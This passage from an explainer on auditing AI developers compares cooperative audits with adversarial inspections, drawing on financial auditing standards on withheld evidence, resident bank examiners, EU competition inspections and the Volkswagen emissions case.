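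None of the audits described here found a developer deliberately deceiving its auditors. But large companies have kept such secrets before, which weakens the usual objection that too many employees would have to keep quiet. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The company sold such cars for more than five years before admitting this in 2015.

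Surprise can reveal deception, as supporters of adversarial inspection assume, but an unannounced visit may not be enough. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed Volkswagen's deception by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, where the software didn't detect that they were being tested. An inspector who arrived unannounced and ran the standard test would have found nothing wrong. AI auditors should therefore vary what they check as well as when they arrive. Unannounced visits also have a drawback, because inspectors may not know which files matter, and staff who feel under suspicion are unlikely to tell them.

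The benefit must also exceed the cost in secrecy, disruption and defensive record-keeping. Suppose an unannounced inspection costs $5 million in lost work, legal fees and the risk of leaks. It has a 50% chance of finding a serious violation in time to prevent $1 billion in harm. If the chance that such a violation exists is 2%, the expected benefit is

0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $10 million,

and the inspection is worth doing. At 0.2%, the benefit falls to $1 million and it isn't. These figures are invented. They also leave out deterrence, which favours inspection, and the loss of candid records, which counts against it. A thief who obtained the model's weights through a careless inspection could do far more than $5 million of damage. The calculation supports adversarial inspection where suspicion or the stakes are high, but not as a routine for every site.

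### What to conclude from withheld evidence

In financial auditing, a scope limitation is a restriction that keeps auditors from evidence they need. Under *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, an international standard, the auditor first asks management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor informs the board and looks for the same evidence elsewhere. If the auditor finds enough evidence that way, there is no scope limitation to report.

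If the search fails, the auditor has to judge how widely an undetected error could affect the accounts. If the possible effects are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor qualifies the opinion, which means approving the accounts with a stated exception. If the possible effects are pervasive, for example because they could extend to a large part of the accounts, the auditor responds as in a group audit, by withdrawing or, if that isn't possible, disclaiming an opinion (stating that they can't give one).

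The American rule, in PCAOB's *AS 3105*, is stricter about restrictions the client imposes. If one significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

An invented AI audit shows how these rules would work. A developer with 100,000 chips makes three statements about the past quarter: it declared every training run above 10^25 FLOP, it tested each model before release, and it monitored all its internal agents. It gives the auditor the job logs of every cluster except one, which has 8,000 chips. The logs of that cluster, it says, would reveal a new training method. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, the cluster could have done

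8,000 × 10^15 × 40% × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is enough for a hidden run two and a half times the limit. The auditor asks again, writes to the board's audit committee, and looks for other evidence. Depending on what turns up, the audit can end in one of three ways.

In the best case, the cloud operator sends its own records directly to the auditor, and they show that the developer rented the cluster for only six days. Even at the full speed of 8-bit arithmetic, twice the 16-bit peak, the chips could have done no more than 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The logs of the other clusters leave no room for the rest of a larger run, and separate records cover testing and monitoring. The auditor can write:

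> In our opinion, the developer's three statements are correct in all material respects.

If the developer owns the chips, there may be no such records. Suppose the auditor can still confirm that the cluster did only training, so that the missing logs affect only the first statement. The conclusion becomes:

> In our opinion, the developer's three statements are correct in all material respects, except for any undeclared training run we might have found in the logs of one 8,000-chip cluster.

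The exception concerns what the logs might have shown. The PCAOB rejects the milder wording "except for the limitation on the scope of our audit" because it emphasizes the restriction rather than its possible effects.

In the worst case, the cluster also ran internal agents and the tests of unreleased models, so the missing logs could undermine all three statements. The auditor then withdraws or writes:

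> We do not express an opinion on the developer's statements. The developer refused us the logs of one cluster, and we could not obtain enough evidence elsewhere.

For AI audits the American default seems better, even in the middle case. The 92% of logs that the developer hands over are a poor guide to the 8% it chose to withhold, although they would be a fair guide if a computer failure had deleted that 8% at random.

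Under both standards, an auditor needs evidence that the statements are wrong before declaring them false, and a refusal alone is not enough. An auditor who has such evidence must report it and may not disclaim an opinion instead.

The standards also forbid an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the whole from then approving parts of it, since readers might remember only the approval. AI auditors should adopt that rule for reassuring findings but still report any problems they found, as ISA 705 requires of financial auditors.

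Deleted records deserve similar treatment. The PCAOB applies the same rule when a company's retention policy has made evidence about an uncertain matter unavailable. A developer may have an innocent reason for deleting checkpoints after 30 days, but the auditor still can't test them. Redactions such as those in METR's November assessment don't limit an audit's scope in this way.

A refusal should also change how suspicious the auditor is. Suppose 2% of developers in this position have a hidden run, and 90% of those would refuse to share the logs. If 30% of honest developers would also refuse, to protect their methods, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden run only to about 6%. The auditor might then offer to read the logs in a locked room or accept a version without job names. If only 3% of all honest developers would refuse that offer too, a second refusal raises the chance to about 38%.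 These percentages are guesses, but the auditor learns much more from a refusal after offering the developer a way to protect its secrets.

Apollo Research has secured a limited form of this rule at OpenAI. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, if OpenAI declines to attest to something that employees told Apollo, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

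### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff with resident bank examiners but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is legal power. Examiners at US national banks work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Federal law lets them investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. The OCC can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, or remove its managers.

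Daily relations are still mostly cooperative. Examiners ask for a file and the bank sends it, because both sides know that refusing could have consequences. A bank can also give its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from anyone else, which removes one common reason for refusing. However, examination reports are confidential, so the public has to trust the OCC to act on them. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings about Anthropic but has no power to act on them.

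Legal powers and a large staff don't guarantee that examiners will look in the right place. In 2012, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A US Senate subcommittee concluded in 2013 that the bank had left data about these trades out of its routine reports to the OCC and had answered requests with blanket assurances and aggregate figures. It criticised the OCC for not following up on warning signs. An AI auditor who receives only average utilisation for each data centre could be misled in the same way.

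Examiners who spend years at one bank may come to see things as its managers do. To limit this, the OCC rotates its lead examiners, and federal law bars a senior examiner from working for the bank for a year after leaving the agency.

### European competition inspections

The European Commission's inspections for suspected breaches of competition law, such as price-fixing, are closer to the adversarial form. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 lets inspectors enter a company's premises, examine and copy its business records, seal rooms, and ask staff to explain facts or documents. They may arrive unannounced. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection ordered by a formal decision, or breaks a seal, risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, even if it never broke competition law. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over one broken seal.

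A decision by the European Commission ordering an inspection must state the inspection's subject and purpose, and the Commission needs reasonable grounds for its suspicion. Inspectors may choose any records related to that subject but may not search for unrelated offences. If they come across evidence of another offence by accident, the Commission may open a new inquiry. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions against the railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had told its inspectors about a further suspicion before an earlier inspection, although the decision ordering that inspection didn't cover it.

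The Commission can't choose companies to inspect at random, because it needs a reason to suspect a company and a random draw doesn't provide one. Bank examiners can look at any loan file without suspecting wrongdoing. An AI authority that wanted to make both random checks and surprise entries would need a different legal basis from the Commission's.

The inspections also show how easily staff can delete digital evidence. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor after learning of the inspection. Inspectors noticed the deletion, and the company helped recover the messages. An AI developer's staff could delete job logs just as quickly, perhaps remotely.

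### What an AI audit could borrow

Developers could adopt several of these features by contract. The contract could specify a question, such as whether agents ran without monitoring in the past quarter, and let the auditor choose any relevant record to inspect. It could also require the developer to stop deleting logs as soon as the auditor names them and to supply a hash of each file, as a digital equivalent of a seal. Auditors could rotate their lead staff and agree not to join the company for a year afterwards.

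The same contract should set out how to settle disputes about secrets. A neutral expert could read the contested record and decide whether the auditor needs it. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised that a board committee will receive the auditors' reports, so an auditor could raise any refusals to share records with that committee before publishing them.

Questioning under oath, forced entry and fines for obstruction require a statute, but a government can pass one for companies on its own territory without a treaty. Illinois could make refusing a record a violation with its own penalty, which would close the gap in its audit law. The EU could add a right of entry to the AI Act, modelled on its competition rules. Lawmakers could also copy the protection banks have when they share privileged documents.

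### When to move from one form to the other

An auditor can reasonably start by cooperating with a developer that has consistent records and shows no sign of concealment. Contradictory records would justify a stricter approach. If a cluster's job log doesn't match its electricity meter readings, the auditor should secure copies of both records before asking for an explanation, then visit at short notice if the explanation fails. A short-notice visit is also justified if the developer refuses a request and has turned down a way of protecting its secrets.

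A credible report from an employee could justify going straight to a surprise inspection, since questions to management might expose the source or prompt someone to delete evidence.

Higher stakes can justify stricter inspection even when no one suspects a violation. In the cost example, a 0.2% chance of a violation didn't justify a $5 million inspection to prevent $1 billion in harm. If the possible harm were $10 billion, the expected benefit would be $10 million and the inspection would be worthwhile. A developer training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore face stricter inspection than it did a year earlier, even with a perfect record.

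A private auditor can't turn a cooperative audit into an adversarial inspection on its own. It can use the rights in its contract, but for anything more it has to turn to a public authority with power to act, and confidentiality terms may prevent that. The contract should therefore list what would trigger an adversarial inspection, specify the notice period and access for each trigger, and permit the auditor to inform the authority. Employees would then have less reason to take a surprise visit as an accusation, and the auditor could more easily return to cooperation if the visit found nothing wrong.
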